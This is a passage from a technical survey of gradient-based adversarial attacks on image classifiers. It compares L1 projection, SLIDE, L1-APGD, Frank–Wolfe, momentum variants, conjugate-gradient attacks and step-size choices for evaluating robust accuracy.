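where $\lambda$ is 0 if the capped changes already fit the budget, and otherwise makes them add up to exactly $\varepsilon$. In the example they add up to 0.7, so $\lambda = 0$ and the result is $(0.1, 0.4, 0.2)$. *Mind the box* shows that this still costs only $d \log d$, and proves that projecting and then clipping never ends farther from the original in L1 distance than the exact projection does. In its simulations with steps that changed fewer than about 50 values, projecting and then clipping ended far inside the L1 ball, while the exact projection stayed on its surface. An attack with the approximate projection therefore has trouble reaching large parts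 of the threat set.

### L1 steps that change many pixels

The steepest L1 step has its own problem, which is that it changes one of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image at a time. Using a budget of 12 requires changes to at least twelve values, and attacks usually run for only tens or hundreds of steps. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, replaced this step with a denser one in an attack they called Sparse L1 Descent, or SLIDE. Each iteration does the following:

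1. Compute the gradient and ignore any pixel that is already at 0 or 1 if the gradient would push it further out.
2. Keep the coordinates whose gradients are largest in absolute value, for example the top 1%.
3. Give each of them the same amount of change, in the direction of its gradient's sign, so that the amounts add up to the step size $\alpha$.
4. Project the total change back onto the L1 ball.

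If the attack keeps two coordinates of the gradient $(3, -1, 0.5)$, the step is $\alpha(0.5, -0.5, 0)$ and the gain is $2\alpha$, less than the $3\alpha$ of the steepest step. Over a whole run, however, keeping several coordinates can raise the loss more. In tests of up to 1,000 steps on undefended MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, SLIDE reached a much higher loss than one-coordinate PGD when its sparsity suited the model.

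Tramèr and Boneh then compared SLIDE with the elastic-net attack, a slower L1 attack, on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with an L1 limit of 2000/255, or about 7.8. SLIDE ran for 100 steps from each of 20 starting points. A network they had adversarially trained with SLIDE classified 66.6% of the images correctly under either attack. A network trained against L∞ attacks classified 19.4% correctly under SLIDE and 17.6% under the elastic-net attack. Only 16.4% of the images withstood all three L1 attacks tried on that network, so SLIDE was competitive but missed some adversarial examples.

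*Mind the box* later explained why dense steps work better. The one-coordinate step is steepest only if pixels can take any value. If the step must also keep the image valid, the best step changes pixels in order of gradient size, largest first, and moves each to the end of its range until the budget runs out. Suppose the pixels are $(0.4, 0.5, 0.8)$, the gradient is $(3, -1, 0.5)$ and the budget is 1. The first pixel can rise by only 0.6, so the remaining 0.4 goes to lowering the second. The expected gain is $1.8 + 0.4 = 2.2$. A one-coordinate step would add the full 1 to the first pixel, and clipping would reduce its gain to 1.8.

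In an image with random pixel values, a pixel can change by one half on average before it reaches the limit of its range, so a budget of $\varepsilon$ allows about $2\varepsilon$ pixel changes. For $\varepsilon = 12$ the exact average is about 24.7, which is close to the 31 values that SLIDE changes at its default setting. The best number of changes varies with the image and the gradient, but SLIDE uses a fixed number.

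### The L1 version of APGD

L1-APGD, the attack introduced in *Mind the box*, combines the exact projection with steps whose density changes during the run. Ordinary APGD halves its step size when progress stalls. The L1 version adjusts the step size and the number of changed values together:

1. Start with steps that change 20% of all values, which is about 614 in a CIFAR-10 image, and a step size equal to $\varepsilon$.
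2. After every 4% of the planned iterations, count how many values differ from the original in the best image found so far. Make the next steps change two-thirds as many.
3. If this number has fallen by more than 5% since the last check, reset the step size to $\varepsilon$ and continue from the best image. Otherwise divide the step size by 1.5, but never let it fall below $\varepsilon/10$.

The early steps explore widely, and later ones refine a few pixels. The stronger variant also starts in a larger set. It runs 30% of its iterations with a limit of $3\varepsilon$, 30% with $2\varepsilon$ and the last 40% with $\varepsilon$, and projects its result onto the smaller set before each new phase. The highest losses probably lie on the edges and corners of the L1 ball, and an attack can take many iterations to find them. These points are inside a larger ball and are easier to approach from there.

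This table gives the robust accuracy of four CIFAR-10 networks at $\varepsilon = 12$, measured on 1,000 test images with a single 100-step run. The SLIDE columns show how much SLIDE's result depends on the share of values each step changes.

| Network trained against | SLIDE, 0.1% | SLIDE, 1% (default) | SLIDE, 3% | SLIDE, 10% | L1-APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 attacks | 74.5% | 66.6% | 64.4% | 65.7% | 61.3% |
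| L1, L2 and L∞ attacks | 71.7% | 53.8% | 51.8% | 64.7% | 50.4% |
| L2 attacks | 47.0% | 32.3% | 45.2% | 65.2% | 27.1% |
| L∞ attacks | 34.0% | 14.2% | 17.0% | 59.4% | 8.0% |

Choosing the wrong density can raise the measured robustness by tens of points. L1-APGD did not require choosing a density, and it beat the default SLIDE by 1.4 to 11.7 points on 11 of the 12 networks in the full comparison. The exception was a network with masked gradients, which a gradient-free attack fooled more often than either L1-APGD or SLIDE did.

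The exact projection accounts for part of this improvement, but it strengthened SLIDE only slightly, so most of the gap seems to come from the adaptive steps and the larger starting sets. In tests on two networks, 25 steps of the simpler variant of L1-APGD, which stays within $\varepsilon$ throughout, gave a lower robust accuracy than 100 steps of SLIDE.

Some published accuracies under attack were far too high. Pratyush Maini and colleagues had reported 53.0% and 54.0% for two networks trained against all three norms. Five runs of L1-APGD with each of two losses lowered these to 46.5% and 46.8%. For another network, the same attacks lowered the reported accuracy from 59.63% to 7.7%.

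Step density affects training too. Tramèr and Boneh found that a network trained with a fixed density resisted only similar attacks, so they varied the density at random and doubled the number of steps from 10 to 20. *Mind the box* reports that a network trained on ten-step SLIDE examples kept its accuracy under SLIDE while its accuracy under L1-APGD fell to nearly zero. This resembles the catastrophic overfitting of FGSM training, but it happened with a multi-step attack. Training on ten-step L1-APGD examples avoided this failure and produced a network with 59.7% robust accuracy under the strongest combination of attacks, compared with 51.8% for the next best network. One hypothesis is that a fixed density shows the network only a narrow range of perturbations, but nobody has confirmed this.

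Attacks under an L1 limit tend to make large changes to a few pixels. *How Much Do ℓ₁ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) tests whether this is necessary by keeping the L1 budget and also capping the change to each value, which requires only a smaller $r_i$ in the exact projection. In each of the 18 combinations of attack, model and dataset tested on undefended networks, some cap of 32/255 or less kept at least 95% of the attack's original success. The median was 97%, but the caps were selected by the 95% criterion, so the median is less informative than the fact that a suitable cap always existed. Results varied more on adversarially trained networks.

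Their experiments also show why the attack should project at every step. Clipping only the finished perturbation to the cap lowered attack success by up to 88 percentage points compared with enforcing the cap at every step, because the attack could not use the freed budget elsewhere. On one ImageNet model, a cap of 4/255 raised the success of L1-APGD from 63.5% to 67.25%. Every capped perturbation is also allowed without the cap, so the uncapped attack must have missed adversarial examples within its constraints.

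### Frank–Wolfe steps

Another way to handle the threat set is never to leave it. The Frank–Wolfe method, which dates from 1956, finds the point $s_t$ in the set where the linearized loss is highest and moves part of the way there:

$$x_{t+1} = (1 - \gamma_t)\,x_t + \gamma_t\, s_t, \qquad 0 \le \gamma_t \le 1.$$

The threat set contains the line segment between any two of its points, so the new point needs no projection. Finding $s_t$ is the steepest-ascent problem again, with $\varepsilon$ as the step size and the original image as the starting point. For L∞, the solution is $x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$, the FGSM example for the current gradient.

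Frank–Wolfe follows a different path from PGD. Suppose $\varepsilon = 1$, two pixels have each risen by 0.5, and the gradient now indicates that the first should be raised and the second lowered. A PGD step of 0.5 moves both by the same amount, to $(1, 0)$. A Frank–Wolfe step with $\gamma = 0.5$ goes halfway to $(1, -1)$ and reaches $(0.75, -0.25)$, so the pixel that was further from its target moves more.

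Chen and colleagues proposed the method for attacks because it tends to produce smaller changes than PGD, which often ends on the boundary of the threat set. Smaller changes help an attacker remain unnoticed, but they don't affect robust accuracy, which counts every point in the set equally. Their L∞ version computes $s_t$ without accounting for the pixel range, so it still needs a clip after each step.

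For L1, avoiding the sorting step is more attractive, but the evidence conflicts. Tramèr and Boneh found that a Frank–Wolfe attack reached a much lower loss than SLIDE. They suspected that its step sizes, which shrank in proportion to $1/t$, gave the first few gradients too much influence. *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (Korotkova and Katrutsa, 2025) found that Frank–Wolfe did better than PGD. Ten Frank–Wolfe steps reduced a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 94.37% to 92.08%, while ten PGD steps reduced it to 94.19%. But the network had no defense, and the largest L1 limit tested was 64/255, about a forty-eighth of the usual 12. The PGD attack also changed nearly all 3,072 values, whereas ten steepest L1 steps from the original image can change at most ten. The result is therefore not evidence against SLIDE or L1-APGD.

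Frank–Wolfe steps also make attacks practical under norms between L1 and L2, for which projection is awkward. In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓₚ Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) used a variant that keeps pixel values in their valid range and found that values of $p$ from 1.3 to 1.5 gave the best compromise between changing few pixels and changing them smoothly. They chose a separate $\varepsilon$ for each norm so that every attack cut accuracy to a third of its normal value, so the norms can't be ranked by attack strength from their results.

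With $\gamma_t = 1$, a Frank–Wolfe step replaces the current change with a point on the edge of the set. *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* (2025), which studies networks for physical simulation, therefore separates two decisions: whether to add a step or replace the current change, and whether to use the steepest direction or the raw gradient. Researchers disagree about the second decision for classifiers under an L∞ limit.

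### Sign steps or raw gradients

The case for the sign step assumes a linear loss and a single step that isn't cut short by a limit. Over many steps, the sizes of the gradient entries, which the sign step discards, might be useful. In *Rethinking PGD Attack*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) compared sign steps with raw steps, which add $\alpha g$ directly, in 19 combinations of model and L∞ limit. With seven steps and a step size tuned for each method, sign steps gave lower robust accuracy in 15 of the 19 combinations.

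Yang and colleagues argue that sign steps make a stronger attack because raw steps barely move the pixels with small gradients. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with a limit of 8/255, seven sign steps brought 86.9% of pixel values to the edge of their permitted range, compared with 59.1% for raw steps. Robust accuracy was 43.19% with sign steps and 44.54% with raw steps. They also offer a supporting theorem, but it only sets an upper bound on how much the loss can rise for a given change, so it doesn't show that larger changes raise the loss more.

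They then altered the raw attack to keep a hidden, unclipped copy of the perturbation. The new attack, which they call raw gradient descent (RGD), adds each gradient to the hidden copy and clips only the version that it feeds to the network. Suppose a pixel has a limit of 1 and receives a gradient of 5 followed by one of −1, with $\alpha = 1$. Ordinary raw PGD clips the pixel to 1 after the first step and then lowers it to 0. In RGD, the hidden value goes from 5 to 4 and the pixel stays at 1, so a weak gradient can no longer cancel a strong earlier one.

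RGD did better than sign-based PGD in 17 of the 19 comparisons and tied in the other two. On the network above, it reached 42.88%. Its advantage was at most 1.15 points and shrank as the number of steps grew. Using RGD for the first two steps of a 100-step APGD attack lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.33 points. The choice matters for short attacks, such as those in adversarial training, but very little for a thorough evaluation.

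RGD differs from PGD both in dropping the sign and in keeping the hidden copy. Dropping the sign alone usually made the attack weaker, and the raw attack became the stronger one only with the hidden copy, so the results don't show that raw gradients are better in themselves. The hidden copy equals $\alpha$ times the sum of all past gradients, so the benefit may come from accumulating them. Raw steps also need far more tuning than sign steps, which have the same size on every model. Input gradients can be so small that Yang and colleagues searched step sizes from 1 up to at least 30,000.

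Tao and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that sign steps can fail to converge even on simple problems with a single peak. Consider the loss $-|a+b| - 2|a-b|$, which is highest at $(0,0)$. At $(1, 0.5)$ the gradient is $(-3, 1)$, so a sign step lowers $a$ and raises $b$ by the same amount. Once $b$ exceeds $a$, the gradient becomes $(1, -3)$ and the next step does the reverse. The sum $a+b$ therefore stays at 1.5, whatever the step size. Raw gradient steps preserve the unequal magnitudes of 3 and 1, and seven of them with $\alpha = 0.1$ reduce the sum to 0.1. *Norm-Constrained Flows and Sign-Based Optimization* (2025) also derives a slower guaranteed rate for sign steps than for ordinary gradient steps when many coordinates contribute to the curvature.

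These arguments are weaker when the best point is at a corner of the L∞ box, as it is for a nearly linear loss, because sign steps reach corners quickly. Tao and colleagues propose dividing each gradient entry by an average of its past sizes instead of its current size, much as the optimizer Adam does. They designed their attack mainly to produce examples that also fool other models, so its success at that does not show whether it finds more adversarial examples on the model under attack.

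## Momentum and Nesterov variants

PGD uses each gradient for only one step. An attack with momentum keeps a running sum of its gradients and steps along that sum. Gradient components that keep the same sign from step to step build up in the sum, while those that alternate in sign cancel. RGD also accumulates gradients, but it uses their sum as the perturbation itself, while a momentum attack uses the sum only to choose the next step. Boris Polyak introduced momentum to optimization in 1964, and it is now standard in training neural networks.

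### The momentum iterative method

Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, added momentum to BIM and called the result MI-FGSM. It starts at the original image with $g_0 = 0$ and repeats two updates:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x_t), y)}{\|\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x_t), y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big\{\, x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1}) \,\big\}.$$

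The decay factor $\mu$ sets how fast old gradients lose influence. At $\mu = 0$ the attack is BIM, and at $\mu = 1$ every past gradient counts equally. Dong and colleagues divide each gradient by its L1 norm because gradient sizes vary a lot between steps, and a single large gradient could otherwise dominate the sum. Any other norm would work too. They set the step size to $\varepsilon/T$ for $T$ steps, so a pixel reaches the limit only if every step moves it the same way. For an L2 limit, the update uses $g_{t+1}/\|g_{t+1}\|_2$ instead of the sign of $g_{t+1}$.

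### The look-ahead gradient

Lin, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*, changed where the attack computes its gradient. Their NI-FGSM, which adapts a method that Yurii Nesterov published in 1983, first jumps ahead along the accumulated direction:

$$x_t^{\mathrm{nes}} = x_t + \alpha\mu\, g_t.$$

The Nesterov variant computes the gradient at a look-ahead point, where momentum alone would take the attack from $x_t$. It adds this gradient to the running sum, as in the standard momentum attack, and then takes the step from $x_t$. If momentum is about to carry the attack past a peak in the loss, the gradient at the look-ahead point may already point back toward the peak.

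The loss $-|a+b| - 2|a-b|$ from the previous section shows both effects. Its peak is at $(0,0)$, and plain sign steps from $(1, 0.5)$ never get closer to it in the sum $a+b$. Here are three steps of each attack with $\alpha = 0.6$, $\mu = 1$ and a limit wide enough not to matter:

| Steps taken | BIM | MI-FGSM | NI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0.5), loss −2.5 | (1, 0.5), loss −2.5 | (1, 0.5), loss −2.5 |
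| 1 | (0.4, 1.1), loss −2.9 | (0.4, 1.1), loss −2.9 | (0.4, 1.1), loss −2.9 |
| 2 | (1, 0.5), loss −2.5 | (−0.2, 0.5), loss −1.7 | (−0.2, 0.5), loss −1.7 |
| 3 | (0.4, 1.1), loss −2.9 | (−0.8, −0.1), loss −2.3 | (0.4, −0.1), loss −1.3 |

The first two normalized gradients are $(-0.75, 0.25)$ and $(0.25, -0.75)$. Both contain the same small component, $(-0.25, -0.25)$, which lowers $a+b$. The remainder is $(-0.5, 0.5)$ in the first and $(0.5, -0.5)$ in the second. This larger, alternating part determines the signs, so BIM moves back and forth. In the momentum sum, the alternating part cancels and $(-0.5, -0.5)$ remains, so both pixels decrease.

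At the third step, MI-FGSM lowers both pixels again and overshoots. NI-FGSM takes its gradient at $(-0.5, 0.2)$, where $a+b$ is already negative and the normalized gradient is $(0.75, -0.25)$. Adding this to the sum gives $(0.25, -0.75)$, so $a$ rises instead of falling further.

Momentum can also slow an attack. In the earlier two-pixel example, $a + b(0.6 - 2a)$, the gradient for $b$ turns negative after two steps and stays negative. MI-FGSM with $\mu = 1$ and the same step size reverses $b$ one step late and needs eleven steps instead of nine to reach the best corner.

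The size of NI-FGSM's look-ahead depends heavily on how the attack normalizes the gradient. NI-FGSM divides each gradient by the sum of its absolute entries, so the absolute entries of $g_t$ add up to at most $t$. A 299×299 color image has 268,203 values. With a step size of 1.6 pixel levels and ten accumulated gradients, the look-ahead changes each value by at most 0.00006 levels on average, so NI-FGSM as written is almost the same attack as MI-FGSM. Dividing by the mean absolute entry instead of the sum would make the look-ahead 268,203 times larger. This change would not affect MI-FGSM, which uses only the signs of $g_t$.

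### Fooling the attacked model and fooling others

An adversarial example transfers if it also fools models other than the one whose gradients produced it. Transfer matters to an attacker who has no access to the target model and must compute examples on a different one. White-box robust accuracy depends only on whether the attack fools the model whose gradients it uses. A change to the attack can therefore increase transfer without lowering white-box robust accuracy, or the reverse.

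Dong and colleagues measured both on 1,000 ImageNet images that all their models classified correctly. They computed these examples on Inception v3, with ten steps for the iterative attacks, $\mu = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 16$ on the 0–255 scale:

| Attack | Inception v3 (attacked) | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3% | 28.2% | 26.2% | 25.3% |
| BIM | 100.0% | 22.8% | 19.9% | 16.2% |
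| MI-FGSM | 100.0% | 48.8% | 48.0% | 35.6% |

Momentum more than doubled BIM's success on the other models but made no difference on the attacked model. When Dong and colleagues attacked three other networks in turn, MI-FGSM's success on the attacked network either matched BIM's or was 0.1 points lower. They nevertheless describe momentum as raising success on the attacked model as well as on the others, and these figures don't support the claim about the attacked model.

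Lin and colleagues found the same pattern for NI-FGSM. Their examples, also computed on Inception v3, fooled that model 100% of the time, compared with 99.9% for BIM and 99.5% for PGD. The NI-FGSM examples fooled Inception v4 52.6% of the time, compared with 20.7% for BIM and 17.3% for PGD. They compared NI-FGSM with MI-FGSM only in a graph, where NI-FGSM had a higher success rate at every number of steps.

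NI-FGSM's advantage over MI-FGSM is small and inconsistent. Tao and colleagues computed adversarial examples on a ResNet-34 and found that NI-FGSM beat MI-FGSM by 0.3 to 1.5 points on seven other networks. When they attacked three networks at once, NI-FGSM transferred worse than MI-FGSM by 0.7 to 2.7 points.

Transfer also decided the 2017 NIPS competition that made MI-FGSM well known, because the organizers ran every attack's images through every submitted defense. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports that the momentum attack won both the targeted and the non-targeted track. The winning non-targeted entry attacked eight networks together by averaging their logits, because an image that fools several models is more likely to fool another one. In a test with images computed on six other models, an Inception v3 defended by training on one-step adversarial examples from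 other networks misclassified 40.3% of MI-FGSM images and 18.7% of BIM images.

### Why extra steps can hurt transfer

In the table above, FGSM is much weaker than BIM on the attacked model but transfers better. Dong and colleagues explain this by analogy with overfitting, where the attacked model corresponds to the training data and the other models to the test data. Networks learn similar decision boundaries, but each also has its own small irregular regions where it makes mistakes. FGSM's single step is too crude to exploit these regions. An iterative attack that closely follows one network's gradient can end in such a region, where the other networks still classify the image correctly.

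Measurements by Dong and colleagues fit this account. As they raised the number of steps from one to ten, BIM's success on other models gradually fell, while MI-FGSM's stayed high. On Inception v3, the model under attack, the two methods were equally successful throughout. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, cites BIM's decline in transfer as evidence that momentum makes updates more stable. Dong and colleagues also found that successive MI-FGSM perturbations were more similar in direction than BIM's, and that transfer was best with $\mu$ near 1.

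Their second explanation is that steadier steps produce larger changes. With ten steps of $\varepsilon/10$, a pixel that moves up seven times and down three times ends only $0.4\varepsilon$ from its original value, while one that always moves the same way ends $\varepsilon$ away. MI-FGSM images can therefore have a greater L2 distance from the original within the same L∞ limit. Tao and colleagues' results suggest that the difference is visible. On a measure of how far a set of altered images departs from the originals, BIM scored 11.7 and MI-FGSM 30.3. Momentum changes both the direction and the size of the perturbation, so these comparisons don't show how much each contributes to the improvement.

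### Momentum against the attacked model

BIM already fools an ordinary network almost every time, so tests on a single undefended model leave no room for improvement. Tao and colleagues set a harder task in 2025. They attacked three ImageNet networks at once through their averaged logits, with ten steps and $\varepsilon = 8/255$:

| Attack | Inception v3 (attacked) | Inception v4 (attacked) | Inception-ResNet v2 (attacked) | ResNet-101 (not attacked) |
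|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 91.9% | 84.4% | 80.1% | 12.3% |
| AdaGrad | 94.2% | 88.0% | 83.5% | 13.5% |
| NI-FGSM | 97.3% | 95.4% | 91.8% | 29.5% |
| MI-FGSM | 97.5% | 95.7% | 93.1% | 32.2% |
| AdaMI | 98.2% | 96.6% | 96.2% | 32.5% |

AdaGrad rescales each gradient entry based on its past magnitudes, without momentum, and AdaMI combines momentum with a similar rescaling. Momentum accounts for most of the improvement, raising success on the attacked networks by 5.6 to 13 points over BIM. Part of this gain may be due to BIM's step size of $\varepsilon/10$, with which a pixel reaches its limit only if every step moves it in the same direction. A larger step might reduce the difference.

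These three networks had no defense, so the result is weak evidence about robust accuracy. *AttackBench* (2024) notes that papers introducing new attacks test them against older ones with different settings and numbers of calls to the model, which can favor the new attack.

### Adam

Adam, the optimizer that many researchers use to train networks, keeps two running averages for each coordinate. One averages the gradient and the other its square:

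$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2.$$

Adam's step is roughly $\alpha\, m_t/\sqrt{v_t}$, where $m_t$ and $v_t$ are running averages of the gradient $g_t$ and its square, with decay rates $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$. With $\beta_1 = \beta_2 = 0$, Adam uses only the current gradient, and the step becomes $\alpha\, g_t/|g_t|$, which is the sign step. When a coordinate's gradient alternates in sign, $m_t$ shrinks while $v_t$ does not, so Adam takes a smaller step there. MI-FGSM still moves every pixel by the full $\alpha$ unless that pixel's accumulated gradient is exactly zero.

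Gowal and colleagues tested PGD with different optimizers on MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a set of house-number photographs. They found Adam the most consistent and less sensitive to the step size. Sign steps were sometimes more efficient, for example on networks with sigmoid activations, which flatten out for large inputs and make gradients very small. This is probably because a sign step keeps its size when the gradient suddenly shrinks, whereas Adam's steps shrink until its averages have adjusted.

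Sign steps of about $\varepsilon/10$ with cross-entropy were never the best choice on any model tried over a year of testing. But the recommended alternative, which uses Adam, also changes the loss and the step-size schedule, so the comparison doesn't isolate Adam's contribution.

### Conjugate gradients

The conjugate gradient method also adds a multiple of the previous direction to the current gradient, but it computes the multiple afresh at each step:

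$$s_t = g_t + \beta_t s_{t-1}, \qquad \beta_t = \frac{g_t^\top (g_t - g_{t-1})}{s_{t-1}^\top (g_{t-1} - g_t)}.$$

In the zigzag example above, the second step gives $\beta = 16/16 = 1$ and a direction of $(-2,-2)$, which produces the same move as momentum. At the third step the gradient hasn't changed, so the formula would divide by zero. The attack therefore sets $\beta$ to 0 and follows the current gradient alone to $(0.4, -0.1)$, the same point NI-FGSM reached.

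In *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method*, Yamamura, Sato and colleagues (2022) used this direction in an attack called Auto Conjugate Gradient (ACG), which steps along the sign of $s_t$. They compared it with APGD, which has its own momentum term, on 64 robust models from RobustBench. Both attacks used the same step-size rule and ran 100 steps from each of five starting points. ACG found more adversarial examples on 63 models, lowering robust accuracy by 0.14 to 1.18 points more than APGD on 62 of them and by 6.10 points more on the other. On about three-quarters of the models, one run of ACG did at least as well as five runs of APGD, and the two attacks took nearly the same time per step.

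The improvement seems to come from a wider search. At each step, the attack pushes toward the wrong class with the highest logit. On CIFAR-10, ACG changed this class at least once for 42.47% of images, compared with 1.36% for APGD. On images where only ACG succeeded, the two attacks ended with different classes 96.14% of the time. Tests on the model with the 6.10-point gap showed that the early steps mattered most. Starting with conjugate directions and switching to ordinary gradients kept the whole advantage, but the reverse order lost most or all of it. ACG benefits from moving around more, unlike MI-FGSM, where momentum improved transfer by steadying the direction.

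ACG's multiplier sometimes reached about 500, which makes the new direction almost a copy of the last one. In *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, Yamamura, Oe and colleagues (2024) recompute the multiplier from normalized gradients when it grows too large and retune the step-size schedule. Their version lowered a robust ImageNet classifier's accuracy to 60.74%, compared with 60.84% for ACG and 61.34% for APGD. It beat both on more than 90% of 30 newer models. The main exceptions were three models that each combine two networks, where APGD produced the lowest accuracy under one of the two losses tested. On one of these models, APGD lowered accuracy to 40.70%, about 0.9 points below the result of either conjugate-gradient attack.

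### Does sign momentum converge?

When Long, Tao and colleagues (2024) reviewed the question in *On the Convergence of an Adaptive Momentum Method for Adversarial Attacks*, nobody had proved that MI-FGSM or NI-FGSM converges. Momentum overcame the failure of plain sign steps in the zigzag example, but that does not guarantee convergence in general. According to *Adapting Step-size* (2023), it is also unclear whether momentum's usual benefits, faster convergence and escape from poor local optima, carry over to these attacks.

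The theory of Polyak's method does not directly apply to MI-FGSM, which differs from it in several ways. Polyak's update adds a multiple of the last actual move, $x_t - x_{t-1}$, so a pixel that stays at the edge of the threat set has no momentum. In MI-FGSM, $g_t$ can keep growing for such a pixel and delay a later reversal. The sign function and the gradient normalization further complicate the analysis. Many existing proofs also require a momentum parameter that steadily rises or falls during the run, while attacks keep it constant.

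Long and colleagues replaced the sign with a rescaling similar to Adam's and let the momentum parameter adapt to the gradients. For losses with a single peak, they proved that the total shortfall from the best loss over $T$ steps grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$, so the average shortfall shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{T}$. The proof doesn't show that momentum helps, because the bound has the same order without momentum.

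Tao and colleagues proved a similar result for AdaMI. Their result applies to the average of all the points visited, whereas the attack returns the last one. They justify assuming a single peak by noting that the threat set is small, but a small set can still contain several peaks.

Frank–Wolfe attacks have a convergence guarantee that doesn't require the loss to have a single peak. Chen and colleagues replaced the current gradient with an average of past gradients and proved that the attack converges at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$ for smooth losses. Convergence here means approaching a point where no small permitted move raises the linearized loss, which may be a peak lower than the highest one. Korotkova and Katrutsa note that Frank–Wolfe without momentum has the same rate, although the momentum version often appears faster in practice.

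## Step size, iteration budget and Auto-PGD

Every attack described so far needs a step size $\alpha$ and a number of steps $T$. Researchers often pick both by habit, and on some models a poor step size raises the measured robust accuracy by ten percentage points or more. Auto-PGD (APGD) starts with very large steps and halves the step size when progress stalls, so the user sets only the number of steps.

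### Reach

A pixel that moves by $\alpha$ at each step can travel at most $\alpha T$ in $T$ steps. If the attack starts at the original image, $\alpha T$ must be at least $\varepsilon$ for a pixel to reach its limit. After a random start, a pixel may need to move from one edge of its range to the other, a distance of $2\varepsilon$.

Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2 on CIFAR-10, with $\varepsilon = 8$ on the 0–255 scale. These steps have a total reach of 14, and each pixel's allowed range is 16 wide. On MNIST they used 40 steps of 0.01 with $\varepsilon = 0.3$, for a reach of 0.4 and a range 0.6 wide. If a pixel starts at a random point in its range and its gradient never changes sign, it gets to the correct edge with a probability of 14/16, or 88%, on CIFAR-10 and 67% on MNIST. A pixel whose gradient changes sign needs more reach, because each wrong step takes another step to undo.

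Running the MNIST attack for 100 steps instead of 40 raised its reach (step size times number of steps) to 1 and lowered the network's accuracy from 93.2% to 91.8%. On CIFAR-10, going from seven to twenty steps raised the reach from 14 to 40 and lowered accuracy by about four points. The longer runs also recomputed the gradient more often, so these results don't show how much of the drop in accuracy came from reach alone.

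An iterative attack whose steps add up to less than the perturbation limit can be weaker than FGSM, which always reaches the limit in its single step. Ten steps of 0.01, for example, cover at most 0.1, a third of a limit of 0.3. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) found that PGD on classifiers of tabular cybersecurity data was weaker than FGSM with steps of 0.01 and overtook it only with steps of 0.05 or more. The paper attributes the effect to how tabular data is normalized, but the same arithmetic applies to images. The paper recommends a step size of $\varepsilon/T$, with which an attack needs all $T$ steps to reach the limit.

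### Plateaus and cycles

Steps can also be too large. Suppose a single pixel can change by an amount $a$ between −1 and 1, and the loss is $-(a - 0.3)^2$, which peaks at $a = 0.3$. Starting from $a = 0$, a step of 0.5 overshoots the peak to 0.5. The gradient reverses there, so the next step returns to 0. The attack keeps alternating between these two points and never gets closer than 0.2 to the peak. Steps of 0.05 would reach the peak in six moves from 0, but would need 26 from −1, so a 20-step attack starting there would stop at 0.

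Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, found such loops in real networks. PGD is deterministic after its starting point, so if a perturbation repeats exactly, so does everything after it. Sign steps make exact repeats likely because they restrict each pixel's perturbation to a few values. If PGD starts from the original image and takes steps of $\varepsilon/4$, the perturbation of a pixel that never reaches the ends of the valid range can take only nine values, from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$.

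They ran PGD on 12 robust networks for up to 1,000 steps and stopped as soon as a perturbation repeated. On eight of the networks, the median image that withstood the attack was in a loop within 33 to 88 steps. On two others, the median image went through all 1,000 steps without a repeat. The loops lay on the boundary of the threat set. If the loss keeps rising toward a peak outside the set, each step overshoots the best point on the boundary, and the projection returns the image to the boundary on the other side of that point.

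The loss soon stops rising even when the attack doesn't enter an exact loop. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 20 random starts on each of several images, and the loss leveled off after a small number of steps. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes the same pattern with 20 steps of size $\varepsilon/4$ and interprets it as a sign that the attack had nearly converged.

But a flat loss curve is weak evidence of convergence. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps on four adversarially trained networks, using seven fixed step sizes from $\varepsilon/100$ to $2\varepsilon$. At every step size, the loss tended to level off below the value that APGD reached. Extremely small steps delayed the plateau but did not improve the results. A plateau therefore shows that an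 attack has stopped making progress at its current step size, but the threat set may still contain points with higher loss.

### What the number of steps measures

The step count in a label such as PGD-100 is a better guide to an attack's computation than to its strength, which also depends on step size. On one CIFAR-10 defense that Croce and Hein tested, 100-step PGD with cross-entropy and five random starts reduced accuracy to 17.0% with steps of $\varepsilon/10$ and to 4.4% with steps of $2\varepsilon$. On another defense, the smaller steps worked better, reducing accuracy to 1.9% compared with 9.7% for the larger ones. Adding steps may also make no difference. If PGD enters a loop at step 40 of a 1,000-step run, the remaining 960 steps only revisit points that have already failed.

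Each step requires one forward and one backward pass through the network. A 1,000-step attack on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images can take 50 million of these pairs of passes, about as many as 39 epochs of ordinary training on the 1.28 million training images. Most of them go to images that the attack never fools. Doldo and colleagues found that the median fooled image needed only two or three steps, depending on the network. An attack can stop once it fools an image, but the standard PGD implementations in three popular libraries ran all their steps regardless. Stopping at the first repeated perturbation also saves steps on the images that survive. It cut the total number of steps by up to 96% and gave the same robust accuracy, but it saved less than 2% on the two networks where attacks rarely entered loops.

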